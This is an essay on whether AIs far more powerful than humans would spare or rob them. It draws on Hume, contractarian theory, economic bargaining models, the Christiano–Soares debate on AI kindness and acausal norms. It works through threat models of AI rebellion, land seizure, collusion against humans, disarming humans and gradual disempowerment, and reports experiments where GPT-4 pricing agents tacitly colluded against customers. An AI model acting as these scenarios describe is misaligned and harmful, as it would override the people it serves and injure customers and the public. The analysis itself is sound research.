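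Hume's reason is that people have rules of property because the rules are useful. If food were unlimited, nobody would bother to divide it up, and in a shipwreck or a famine people ignore the rules to stay alive. In ordinary conditions, a farmer leaves his neighbour's field alone and gets the same restraint in return. The weak creatures' restraint is worth nothing to him, because they couldn't take his crops anyway. Humans would be in the same position in a world run by AIs. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls Hume's passage controversial and takes it to make rough equality of power a condition of justice.

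Hume says that people already stand in this relation to animals. He adds that Europeans' superiority over American Indians tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position and made them throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity," so the gentleness that was supposed to remain disappeared too.

Contractarian philosophers, who derive moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to, face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* says people have reason to join such an agreement because others could harm them and because everyone can gain by cooperating. Someone who can neither harm the others nor contribute anything gives them no reason to include that person. Gauthier, whose constrained maximizers cooperate only with partners who will cooperate in return, accepted that his theory leaves out animals and the most severely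 disabled people. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, notes that members of the agreement might treat such people kindly, but not as free and equal.

Gauthier added a rule that nobody may enter the bargain with gains they made by leaving others worse off. This would stop the AIs from draining the river first and negotiating afterward. But his theory needs the rule because people who have been robbed won't keep an agreement based on the robbery. If the victims can't do any damage by breaking the agreement, self-interested AIs have no reason to adopt the rule.

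Many philosophers object to contractarianism because it would exclude some disabled people, who they are confident have rights. But a theory can be wrong about what people are owed and still correctly predict what self-interested agents will do.

### The case for peace

Optimists doubt that humans would be as helpless as Hume's creatures. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that most unaligned AIs would have little reason to attack anyone. An AI that wants only paperclips could plan a coup, but the plan might fail, any ally it recruited could expose it, and the fighting would destroy factories it would like to own. It could instead take a job and spend its wages on paperclips, and those wages would be extremely high if it were extremely talented.

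Barnett describes a future in which humans live on income from their capital and on legal privileges such as state pensions, much as retired people do now. The AIs respect these arrangements partly because they inherited human legal traditions and partly because theft would damage a legal system they use themselves. They don't need to share human goals, though Barnett concedes that they may need some willingness to compromise.

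Robin Hanson made a similar argument in 2009. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer, so it matters most whether the locals obey the law and respect property. He thought humans could prosper even in a very strange world if robots kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves. This requires robots to rely on that law, but not to care about humans.

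Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that humans would be safer if AIs had some legal rights, including the rights to own property and make contracts. An AI without rights can lose everything whenever its owner retrains it or shuts it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. Suppose rebelling gives an AI a 10% chance of gaining 100 units and a 90% chance of gaining nothing. An AI that expects its owner to shut it down gets 0 by obeying and an average of 10 by rebelling. If the law lets it earn and keep 20 units, it does better by obeying. But if its chance of success rises above 20%, it will rebel unless its rights have also become more valuable.

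These are good reasons to expect peace while humans and their allies could defeat most rebellions. Barnett also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who pointed out in 1995 that war destroys things the two sides could have divided, so rational opponents should usually be able to find a settlement both prefer. However, the terms of the settlement depend on who would win. Suppose humans and AIs dispute 100 units, a war would destroy 10 of them, and humans have a 1% chance of winning the other 90. Humans can expect 0.9 units from war and AIs 89.1, so both would prefer any settlement that leaves humans with between 0.9 and 10.9 units. The AIs could therefore demand 99 units, and humans would do better to agree than to fight.

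### A job that doesn't pay for food

A common reason for optimism is that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Under the principle of comparative advantage, each side gains by doing the work for which it gives up the least other output. Goldstein and Salib expect such trade to continue between civilizations with very different technology.

Suppose an AI can clean 100 solar panels or make 100 circuits in an hour, while a human can clean 2 panels or make half a circuit. The AI gives up one circuit for every panel it cleans, but the human gives up only a quarter of one. If the AI pays him slightly less than one circuit per panel, it saves a little, and he earns nearly 2 circuits an hour, about four times what he could make himself.

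He could find work of this kind however capable AIs became, as long as dealing with him wasn't too much trouble. But an hour of the AI's time is worth 100 circuits, so his work isn't worth having if the AI spends more than 72 seconds supervising each hour of it.

Even with a job, a human might not earn enough to live. Suppose he earns 2 circuits an hour, but AIs could make 3 circuits with the land and energy needed to keep him alive for each hour he works. They would be willing to pay up to 3 circuits for those resources, so they would outbid him and he would starve while fully employed. Comparative advantage implies that he is better off trading than not trading, but not that he earns enough to survive. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but the work no longer paid for their feed and care. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million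 in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

Unlike a horse, a human can own land. If the man owns the plot that feeds him, he can keep growing food there or rent it out for 3 circuits. People who own enough could therefore live well without useful skills, but people who own nothing would need help. Goldstein and Salib accept that an efficient market can leave some people badly off, and expect governments to correct this by taxing the rich and giving money to the poor. If the unskilled man owned nothing, his survival would then depend on politics rather than trade.

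Ownership matters for pollution and water as well. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make bargaining much cheaper, and cite the economist Ronald Coase's result that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the legal rights. But suppose the river is worth 50 units to the chip factory, and the villagers have only 5 units between them. If the factory owns the river, the villagers can't pay it enough to leave them any water. The factory takes it all, which is efficient by the usual economic measure because the factory would pay more than the villagers can. If the villagers own the river, they can refuse to sell, or hold out for enough money to move somewhere else. The measure counts only what people are able to pay, so cheaper bargaining does little for people with no money and no rights.

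### When robbery pays

Humans who live on their property need AIs to respect it. Suppose an AI gains 1 unit a year by trading with a human town. If its discount factor is 0.95, this is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 units. It could instead seize the town's land, worth 100 units, at a cost of 30. Seizure would bring it 70 units, so it does better to trade only if it expects others to punish the seizure by more than 50 units. In general, trade is better if

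g/(1 − d) > S − C − F,

where g is the yearly gain from trade, d is the discount factor, S is the value of what the AI could seize, C is the cost of seizing it, and F is the expected punishment.

Humans mainly affect g, by being useful, and C, by resisting, and both would probably shrink. If the gain from trading with the town falls to 0.1 units a year, and better robots reduce the cost of seizure to 5, then trade is worth 2 units and seizure 95. The expected punishment now has to be more than 93 to deter the AI. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone will punish it, the punishment itself has to be more than 186.

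Making the AI more patient would not protect the town either, because patience raises the gain from conquest as well as from trade. If the land is worth 100 units because it produces 5 a year, raising the discount factor to 0.99 makes it worth 500. With the original figures for trade and the cost of seizure, the AI would then gain 100 by trading and 470 by seizing the land.

Barnett answers that as a group becomes weaker and easier to harm, others have less reason to harm it. He points out that people rarely attack hunter-gatherers to further their own plans, because hunter-gatherers have little influence over those plans. This is true of most people, but gold miners and loggers have killed indigenous people in the Amazon for the gold and timber on their land. Humans with no influence on AIs would still occupy land, which AIs might want for solar panels.

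So the town's safety depends mostly on whether other AIs would punish the robber. They would have a selfish reason to do so if they also traded with the town, or if they feared that the robber would use the land to become too powerful. But they could also respond to that fear by taking some of the land themselves. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, in which no African government took part, European governments agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, partly to avoid fighting one another over it.

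A single AI that cared about humans might persuade selfish AIs to protect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism describes the philosopher Andrew Cohen's example of Bob, who will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. Similarly, suppose a caring AI offers each of its partners 6 units' worth of trade on condition that they leave a human town alone. A selfish partner would accept if it could gain 4 units by robbing the town, but not if it could gain 7. This protection is limited by what the caring AI has to offer, and it would end if that AI lost its wealth or changed its mind.

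Hume noticed that divisions among the strong can help the weak. He wrote that men acting together could keep women in slavery, but that women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" by winning over individual men. Similarly, an agreement among AIs to rob humans might fail if a few of the AIs had human friends or customers. But Hume was too optimistic in saying that women came to share all the rights of society this way. A married woman in England could not generally own property in her own name until Parliament changed the law in 1870 and 1882.

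A legal system could make punishment more reliable, because nobody would have to decide each time whether a victim was worth defending. But Hanson's legal system still needs judges and police. In human societies, most people feel some obligation to follow rules, so a corrupt judge has to worry about honest colleagues. If nearly every AI obeyed the law only when doing so benefited it, the judges would too. A robber that stood to gain 70 units could offer a judge 20 to ignore the case, and the town might have nothing to offer for a fair hearing. Other AIs would still want honest judges for their own disputes, but they could get them by monitoring only the cases between AIs.

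### Would robbing humans set a precedent?

A robber could also avoid punishment by sharing what it takes with the AIs that might punish it. Suppose ten AIs each do a tenth of the trade with the town. If they seize the land together, each gets 7 of the 70 units and loses trade worth 2, so each gains 5. Every AI that might have punished the seizure is taking part in it.

The best argument against such a robbery is that it would set a precedent. If a majority can vote to rob the town, it can later vote to rob one of the ten AIs. Suppose each AI owns 200 units and would gain 5 from the robbery. Joining is a mistake if it raises an AI's chance of losing its own property by more than 5/200, or 2.5 percentage points, which is quite a low threshold. If AIs thought that robbing humans would seriously weaken property rights, they would have good reason to leave even useless humans alone.

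Barnett adds that AIs have a particular reason to worry about this precedent, because today's best AI will eventually be obsolete and newer models will be able to overpower it. An AI that expects to become old and weak should want a rule against robbing the old and weak, just as young workers have a reason to support pensions. If humans counted as another kind of obsolete agent, the rule would cover them too.

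However, the AIs could adopt a rule that protects obsolete AIs but not humans. Contractarian writing about disability faces a similar problem. The philosopher Lawrence Becker proposed that self-interested people would agree to an insurance scheme that provides decent care for anyone who needs it. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that currently healthy people would want to pay less than disabled people, so the scheme works only if everyone agrees to equal premiums before knowing their own condition. An AI could reasonably insure itself against becoming obsolete, but it would not have the same reason to insure humans, because it already knows it will never become one.

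Colonial law shows that a society can give outsiders weaker property rights than its own members and maintain that distinction. In 1823, the United States Supreme Court held that Indian nations could occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. Settlers could buy and sell land freely among themselves, and their titles remained fairly secure for generations, even though many began with someone taking the land from its previous inhabitants.

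Barnett thinks humans would be safer than animals are, because humans can speak, negotiate and join the AIs' legal system. The Cherokee are a hard case for this argument, because they did all of these things. They adopted a written constitution in 1827, published a newspaper, and won a case in the Supreme Court in 1832. In the same year Georgia began giving their land by lottery to white citizens, who relied on the same sort of property law that had failed to protect the Cherokee. In 1838 federal troops forced most of the Cherokee to leave, and thousands died.

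The political philosopher Carole Pateman calls arrangements of this kind a "settler contract", and Charles Mills describes a similar "racial contract", in which white people agree, often without saying so, to value their own lives more highly and keep political power for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that contractarian theory would condemn such agreements as irrational if the people they exclude could have contributed as partners. If humans had nothing to contribute, this criticism would not apply to AIs that excluded them.

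The line would be harder to draw if human and AI interests were mixed. For example, humans might own shares in the same companies as AIs, hold them through AI-run funds, or replace parts of their brains with computers. The AIs would then have to decide who counted as human, and some might fear being classed as human themselves. But ownership records can make even mixed property easy to separate. During the First World War, the United States government seized the American business of the German company Bayer and sold it to an American firm, without making Americans fear for their own shares.

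The precedent argument is therefore strongest when a single AI robs humans in violation of a general law, because the other AIs can't be sure it will stop at humans. It is much weaker when most AIs openly agree to change the law for humans only. Many AIs might still prefer one rule for everyone, since a simple rule is easier to enforce, but they would have little reason to keep it if that meant giving up something they badly wanted.

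### Losing influence without theft

Humans could lose control of their future even if no AI robbed them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AIs take over these roles, each replacement may be sensible for whoever chooses it, but companies and governments have less and less reason to provide what humans need.

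Losses in one area can also cause losses in another, even if no AI wants power over humans. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has a reason to write laws that suit them. The companies can then use their profits to influence public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to change the laws.

Suppose humans own 99% of the world's wealth, AIs own 1% with full property rights, and everyone keeps their contracts. Humans spend much of their income, so their wealth grows by 5% a year. AIs reinvest nearly all of theirs, so their wealth grows by 20% a year. The AIs would own half of everything after about 34 years and 99% after about 69, although humans would by that later point be about 29 times richer than when they started.

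Barnett thinks such a comfortable retirement would be well worth having, and for those humans it might be. But they would own 1% of the wealth in a world where others had the means to change the law. The property rights that make AIs less likely to rebel would also have let them become this rich. Even without AI property rights, humans could lose power if they still legally owned companies but had to let AIs run them to compete.

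The example also assumes that humans make sensible bargains. An AI could know a person's weaknesses well enough to legally sell them things they would later regret buying. A family that began with 1,000 units and lost 5% of what remained each year through bad deals would have about 77 left after 50 years.

Goldstein and Salib think worries like these overlook how liberal institutions respond to change. They compare such worries to Karl Marx's prediction that industrial capitalism would push down wages and concentrate power until it collapsed. Wages rose instead, and democracies created welfare states. Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller gained enormous early advantages in steel and oil, but their companies do not dominate those industries today. Goldstein and Salib add that nobody in the nineteenth century could have foreseen jobs for ultrasound technicians, so people now should not expect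 to foresee how institutions will adapt to AI.

This is a fair warning against confident predictions of disaster, but the comparison is weakest on Kulveit and colleagues' main worry. Ultrasound technicians have jobs because people have to operate the machines. Industrial machines made many workers more productive, and workers could strike or revolt if they didn't get a share of the gains. Marx may have been wrong partly because industrial societies still needed and feared workers. AIs that could do every job, including policing, would remove both reasons for sharing the gains with people.

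Goldstein and Salib concede that if the risk of revolution fell to zero, elites would have no special incentive to share their wealth. They are not convinced that this will happen, because cheap and powerful new weapons might make ordinary citizens more dangerous to governments. If so, humans might keep some bargaining power, but only by being able to threaten a catastrophe. AIs would then have a strong reason to disarm them first.

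They also suggest that poor AIs might themselves demand redistribution, so rulers who relied on AIs for security would still have someone to fear. This could preserve a welfare state that doesn't support humans. In the future Barnett describes, humans live on capital and may be among the richer members of society, so poor AIs could demand that the government tax humans to pay for computing power.

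Democracy would not necessarily prevent this. Leaders who need millions of supporters have reason to provide public goods, but they choose the ones their supporters want. Humans want clean air and farmland, while AI voters might prefer cheap electricity and cold air to cool their computers. Goldstein and Salib recognize that democracy would need new rules if AIs could vote, because AIs are so easy to reproduce. With ten billion human voters and a hundred billion AI voters, humans would have about 9% of the vote. Humans could try to secure a larger share through a constitution while AIs still needed their consent. But a constitutional right to vote did little for Black citizens in the American South once federal troops stopped protecting them.

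## Why the strong might still spare the weak

The villagers downstream from the chip factory would be safest if some of the AIs cared what happened to them. An AI that cared would have a reason to spare them even if they had nothing to sell and no other AIs enforced a rule against harming them.

Even very slight concern for humanity might be enough for an advanced AI to spare it, because doing so could take only a tiny share of the AI's resources. The Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI could leave the planet that light and capture all the rest, and the share it gave up would shrink further once it reached other stars. It could give up even less by moving people into an artificial habitat. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, nearly 20 times as much power as humanity uses now.

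### Christiano against Soares

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, would like even very alien minds to get what they want. But in his 2023 post "Cosmopolitan values don't come free", he says he thinks humans have such cosmopolitan values because of particular features of their evolution and history, so an AI that came about differently would lack them unless its makers knew how to put them there.

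Paul Christiano accepted that these values aren't guaranteed, but he objected to a stronger view, which he attributed to Soares and Yudkowsky, that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a later forum post, reprints much of the exchange. Christiano used "kindness" narrowly, to mean caring whether existing weak agents get what they want. He measured it by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on this, and thought that humans collectively spend much more than a millionth. People kill cows for meat, but most would not kill one for a trivial reason.

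Christiano thought his opponents were about 90% sure that an AI's share would be below a trillionth. That is a million times smaller than the share he estimated for humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. One example is weak evidence, but he thought it was better than guesses about minds in general.

He also argued that an agent with many different preferences has many chances to include a kind one. Suppose an AI has 1,000 unrelated preferences, each with a 0.1% chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 5,000 preferences, it is over 99%. But the argument works only if the preferences are unrelated. If one feature of the AI's training made all of them unkind, having more of them wouldn't help.

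Christiano pointed out that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI was going to kill it. Humans would therefore ask this question even if they weren't kind. This answers the obvious worry that people chose the question to match a trait humans happen to have, as they would if they asked whether AIs will love art.

Even so, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. Rapid industrialization and conflict were among the likely causes. An AI could care slightly about people and still kill them if sparing them was too much trouble.

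### The accidents behind human kindness

Yudkowsky had argued that human kindness depended on a series of accidents. Christiano's summary of the list includes these:

- People needed to trade favours.
- They weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favours and family relationships.
- The people around them were usually their allies.
- They used empathy to work out what others were thinking.
- They came to believe in religions and objective moral truths, for reasons specific to their history.
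- Evolution did not go on shaping them for long after they became clever enough to manage without kind feelings.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that human concern for others depends on particular features of how we evolved. Our ancestors could predict one another by using their own brains as a model. This ability isn't fully separate from our own feelings, so we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI has no toes and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. Aliens who were better at arithmetic might have evolved instincts that tracked exactly who shared 50% of their genes and who shared 12.5%, and never developed a general goodwill that could extend to strangers.

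They also credit Christianity with an important part in ending slavery, because it taught that God made all human beings. They would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about anyone outside their own kind, and they think an AI is much less likely to have such concern.

Christiano replied that a long list of accidents supports the opposite conclusion, because if many separate accidents made humans kinder, other species probably had some of their own that did the same. Whether he is right depends on how the causes combine. Suppose ten features each occur independently in half of all intelligent species. All but 1 in 1,024 species will have some kindness if any one feature is enough to produce it, but only 1 in 1,024 will if all ten are required.

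Christiano's version seems more plausible for very slight kindness, since empathy and the habit of trading favours each seem able to produce it on their own. But the full cosmopolitan ideal, in which every sentient being matters, may well have needed several of these causes at once. Human societies took a long time to come up with it and have rarely lived by it.

Training could make AIs kind. Christiano noted that developers train AIs to imitate humans, in settings where being kind to humans works well and people expect AIs to seem kind. Yudkowsky expects such training to produce something that resembles kindness only until circumstances change, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat that now leads them to ice cream. Christiano objected that weaker influences than these had left humans with real kindness, even in circumstances their ancestors never met.

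However, he found one of Yudkowsky's points convincing. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If that training includes enough cases where kindness is a serious disadvantage, the AI will eventually stop being kind.

Today's language models also learn from cruel people. One commenter on the forum post points out that a model trained only to predict text can imitate every degree of kindness found in books and online. Another doubts that a model's kind words reflect a preference for being kind, which again raises the problem of telling motives from habits.

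### Caring about people in the wrong way

Soares mainly replied that an AI could care about people without caring in a way they would like. He granted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to satisfy their preferences in exactly the right way. But he doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. Similarly, even if satisfying people's preferences would take very little of an AI's resources, that would not protect people if the AI preferred to use those resources for something else.

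In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give further examples of how an AI that cared about humans might still cause bad outcomes for them. It might grant every wish, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might copy their brains into a simulated world and leave them alone there, where the first person to master the system would become a permanent dictator. They compare this to people who love nature but might still remove its most painful parasites if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change some things about them.

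Christiano thought this overlooked how people ordinarily try to help. People try something else if the creatures they are helping hate the plan. Respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their independence, and he thought an AI could do this well enough to avoid killing everyone without a complete theory of what people would want if they were wiser. Soares answered that people might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Teenagers, for example, might permanently commit themselves to a foolish philosophy if someone gave them the power.

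The exchange led Soares to take a little more seriously the possibility that an unaligned AI would keep people alive and change them to suit itself, though that outcome would be little comfort.

Carlsmith's idea of niceness, as a direct response to what others want, helps to separate the problems in these examples. The villagers' wish not to die is itself a reason for a nice agent not to kill them, though other reasons could outweigh it. An agent that only liked having happy villagers around would lack this reason. It would see replacing them with happier, healthier and more grateful people as an improvement, even if the current villagers objected.

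Carlsmith observes that some human moral theories fail this test. Under classical utilitarianism, people should produce as much happiness as possible. In theory, a powerful enough utilitarian should therefore turn everyone's bodies into whatever material produces pleasure most efficiently. A paperclip maximizer would have the same reason to get rid of existing people, except that it would be making paperclips instead of pleasure.

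The same distinction explains why niceness fits well with liberal norms. Carlsmith imagines a group of law-abiding humans whose main aim in life is to fill their houses and gardens with paperclips. Most liberals would leave them alone, as they would a stamp collector, even if they thought the paperclips were a waste of metal. He calls the wish to control what others do with their own property a "meddling preference". Niceness has limits too, and he doesn't think people should give weight to a sadist's wishes or let parents abuse their children at home.

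An AI that was nice in Carlsmith's sense would have a reason not to redesign people against their will. It could still misunderstand what they wanted, but it would have reason to keep listening and correct its mistakes. The worst remaining danger would be irreversible mistakes, such as granting a wish for humanity's destruction. But Carlsmith doesn't predict that AIs will be nice, or claim that many kinds of agent would converge on such an ethic.

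### Cruelty and reflection

If AIs acquire small amounts of many human preferences, they may acquire the enjoyment of revenge and of having power over others along with kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares note that unless an AI tended to pick up the preferences that people speak well of, it would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven. An AI with a little kindness and a little spite could be worse for people than one that had neither and killed them quickly.

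Christiano explicitly left spite out of his argument, which concerned only whether AIs would be indifferent. But an agent can seriously harm the weak without spite. One commenter on the exchange points out that people may spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but they spend far more on getting meat, eggs and cheese from them. A chicken on a factory farm gains little from animal charities. To protect people, an AI's kindness has to outweigh whatever use it has for them, including any use that requires keeping them alive.

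Oliver Habryka, who also replied to Christiano, said that an AI might start out kind and lose its kindness by thinking about it. He compared kindness to the concern people once had for gods and for the spirits that made plants grow. People who stopped believing in such spirits had concluded that the idea didn't describe anything real, and they didn't feel they had become crueller. An AI might similarly decide that "existing", "weak" and "agent" are confused ideas, and direct its kindness towards beings that could exist instead of those that do.

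Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, thought this implied that humans would choose human extinction if they reflected long enough, which he found implausible. He expected that most people would still want to preserve anyone who wished to live. He added that agents may make binding promises before they finish reflecting, so their early values could still matter.

Bostrom's argument that agents protect their final goals gives some support to Greenblatt. An AI that cares about the villagers has reason to avoid self-improvement that would make it stop caring. But it can't easily protect a goal if it doesn't yet know what the goal means in unfamiliar cases. Habryka expected different minds to settle such cases very differently, and people would be relying on the AI to decide in their favour.

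### Why competition makes kindness expensive

Competition could also eliminate slight kindness. One commenter argues that concern for humans would survive only if AIs learned to coordinate before many generations of AIs had built their successors. Christiano replies that kindness this slight would barely affect an agent's success. If it reduced an AI's growth by a billionth in each generation, then after a million generations the AI would have only about 0.1% fewer descendants than an otherwise identical one.

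That argument is convincing as long as sparing people takes so little of an AI's resources, but it would take the largest share at the beginning, when the AIs have only the Earth to use and are competing for it. Suppose two AIs are racing to build factories, and heat from the factories will kill everyone unless one AI slows down to build shelters. If slowing down raises its chance of losing by 1 percentage point, and the loser gets nothing, its expected loss is a hundredth of what it could have won. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for people would not build the shelters, because that loss is ten million times as large.

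Another commenter makes a similar point about an all-out race, but is fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before their industry boiled the oceans. Very slight kindness would therefore protect people best if the AIs had stopped competing or had never competed much.

### Someone stronger

An AI with no kindness at all might still spare the weak in case it one day met someone stronger. Christiano remarked that human kindness is hard to separate from the thought that our positions could have been reversed. A purely selfish agent can have the same thought. Sparing the weak is in its interest if

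p × r × L > c,

where p is the chance that it will fall into the power of a stronger agent, r is how much its own mercy would increase its chance of receiving mercy, L is what it would otherwise lose, and c is the cost of sparing the weak. If p is 1%, r is 0.1% and L is everything it has, mercy is worth one part in 100,000 of its resources. That is 10,000 times as much as it needs to be if sparing people uses up a billionth.

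The weak point is r, because the stronger agent would have to learn how the AI had treated people and care about it. It might instead reward AIs that had wasted no resources on useless creatures, which would make r negative. A norm of mercy could give the stronger agent a reason to prefer merciful AIs, but the agent would have a selfish reason to follow the norm only if it feared an even stronger agent.

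An agent that knows it is the strongest anywhere has no such reason to spare the second strongest. The second strongest can foresee this, so it gains nothing by sparing the third, and so on down to humans. Cooperation breaks down in the same way in a repeated game with a known last round. The argument works only if every agent remains unsure whether it is the strongest. In a universe this large, that uncertainty might be reasonable for a very long time.

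An AI may also be unsure whether its world is real. Human civilizations that succeed in aligning their AIs and become rich could simulate unaligned AIs at the moment of takeover. They could then reward those that spared people by making some of what they value, such as paperclips, in the real universe. An AI about to take over couldn't rule out being in one of these simulations, so it might spare people just in case. This would take only a small share of its resources. If the AI thought there was a 1% chance that it was in such a simulation, a reward of only a ten-millionth of the resources it could otherwise win would be enough to justify giving up a billionth of them to spare people.

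Habryka considered arguments from such trades stronger than the argument from kindness, but noted that they depend on people having some chance of solving alignment. If every civilization fails to solve it, nobody friendly to humans is left to offer the reward. The AI might also find a way to tell simulations from reality, or doubt that anyone would run this particular test. Other simulators could reward the opposite behaviour.

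### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, puts these possibilities into a more general argument. He uses "cosmic host" for the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. He thinks one probably exists. The universe, or a multiverse, may be large enough to contain many advanced civilizations. We may live in a simulation that someone else controls. The host could also be a god, or superintelligent AIs that humans have yet to create.

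The host might care about places it can't reach. Bostrom suggests that it could still influence them if the agents there cared about something in the host's own region. Suppose an AI near the Sun wants paperclips to exist, no matter where. A distant civilization could decide to make some if it predicted that the AI would follow certain rules. The AI could work this out and follow the rules, even though the two never communicated.

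Members of the host might share norms because advanced societies tend to develop similar values, or because the members coordinate despite having different ones. A newcomer would have selfish reasons to follow these norms if doing so affected how others treated it. Bostrom adds that there may be moral reasons too, just as a strong passenger in a sleeping compartment may have a duty to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even though nobody could stop him from closing it. But he recognizes that moral reasons would affect only an AI with moral motives.

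The norms might not protect humans, and Bostrom doesn't argue that they would. His main conclusion is that people should build superintelligent AIs that respect the norms, whatever they are. He allows that the host may be divided, and that its norms may give more weight to members with more power or resources. Under a rule of one vote per unit of energy, humans would have almost no say. If most of the host's members were unaligned AIs with a common goal, they might want human attempts at alignment to fail.

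Bostrom also notes that selfish reasons for following norms can depend on ignorance, much as Becker's insurance scheme works only if people join before they know their condition. An AI might spare humans while it was unsure of its place in the universe, then stop once it had explored enough to conclude that it was safe.

### Norms among strangers who never meet

In acausal trade, two agents cooperate because each can predict what the other would do, as the AI and the distant civilization did with the paperclips. Working out particular trades with unknown partners would be extremely difficult. In *Acausal normalcy*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch instead considers the norms that a whole society of civilizations that can't communicate might follow. Each civilization would have some influence over what the society valued or tolerated, and could refuse to trade with those that broke its norms.

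The civilizations would need to arrive at the same norms without discussing them. Critch's answer is that they could use Schelling points, which are choices that people expect one another to make even when they can't communicate. Two friends who lose each other in a city, for example, might both go to the main railway station. Critch argues that what is common among civilizations can likewise become a Schelling point for what they agree to regard as right. If nearly all of them respected boundaries, such as by not seizing what belongs to others, a new AI could guess that this was the norm and follow it.

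A norm about boundaries would suit humans because they wouldn't have to offer anything in return for being left alone. But the AI would first have to decide whose boundaries count. A reader commenting on *Acausal normalcy* raises this question and supposes that the cooperators would be those who honestly try to work out the norms and follow them. Most people have never heard of acausal norms, so a strict version of this rule could exclude them. Powerful civilizations might also respect boundaries only among themselves, as the colonial powers did.

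The AI would also have to guess what behavior is common from very little evidence, and its guess could be bad for humans. If most civilizations end because their own AIs kill them, an AI that wanted to behave normally might conclude that it should do the same.

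## How cooperating AI agents have treated outsiders

Nobody can yet observe a society of powerful AIs, but groups of today's agents already cooperate in ways that affect people outside the group. In the simplest case, the agents are sellers and the outsiders are their customers.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Two sellers that both charge high prices are cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each could defect by undercutting the other, but doesn't because the other would then cut its price too. Economists call this collusion, or tacit collusion if the sellers have no agreement, and their customers pay for it.

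Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether language models would collude in a study they first circulated in 2024. Two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. Each could see past prices and sales and leave notes for itself, but couldn't send messages to the other. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention colluding. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the three researchers claim that theirs was the first experiment on autonomous collusion by language models.

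The simulated market came from earlier work by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. Each item takes 1 unit of money to make, and the share of potential customers who buy from the first seller is

exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. The table shows what this formula implies if the sellers compete, and if they set the prices that maximize their joint profit.

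| | Competition | Full collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Profit per seller, for each potential customer | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Potential customers who buy | 94% | 73% |

Full collusion would raise the price by almost a third and the share of potential customers who go without the product from 6% to 27%. The GPT-4 agents' prices settled above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the agents were warned not to undermine profitability than when they were told that a lower price usually sells more units. The agents' notes showed that they were trying to avoid a price war.

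The result extends to other models and to markets with more than two sellers. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers, and at least one model kept prices above the competitive level in both. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which language-model firms divided up markets without communicating, each specializing in some products and leaving others to its rivals.

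Collusion may be harder to keep up in real markets, where sellers differ more. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out earlier studies mostly used identical or nearly identical agents, and shows with a pricing model that differences in patience undermine collusion. The repeated prisoner's dilemma explains why. With the solar and factory AIs' payoffs, an agent needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep cooperating. If one seller's is 0.9 and the other's is 0.4, the impatient seller will undercut the patient one, and customers benefit.

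Calvano's own experiments are relevant to the convergence claim because his sellers were simple programs that had not been trained on any human text. They tried out prices and gradually came to favour the most profitable ones. They learned to keep prices high and to punish a price cut with a temporary price war. Some economists suspect that such results are accidents that happen when programs stop experimenting too soon. But if the punishment is real, competition alone produced a cooperative norm that served only the sellers.

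The experiments show that an agent can learn to cooperate with a rival without becoming more considerate towards the people they both affect. The agents had instructions to maximize profit but none to consider customers. The experiments don't show that AI sellers are worse than human ones, who also collude when they can.

### A preference for machine-written text

AIs could also disadvantage people without cooperating. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had language models choose between two items, such as products or scientific papers, one described by a human and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly chose the item that a model had described.

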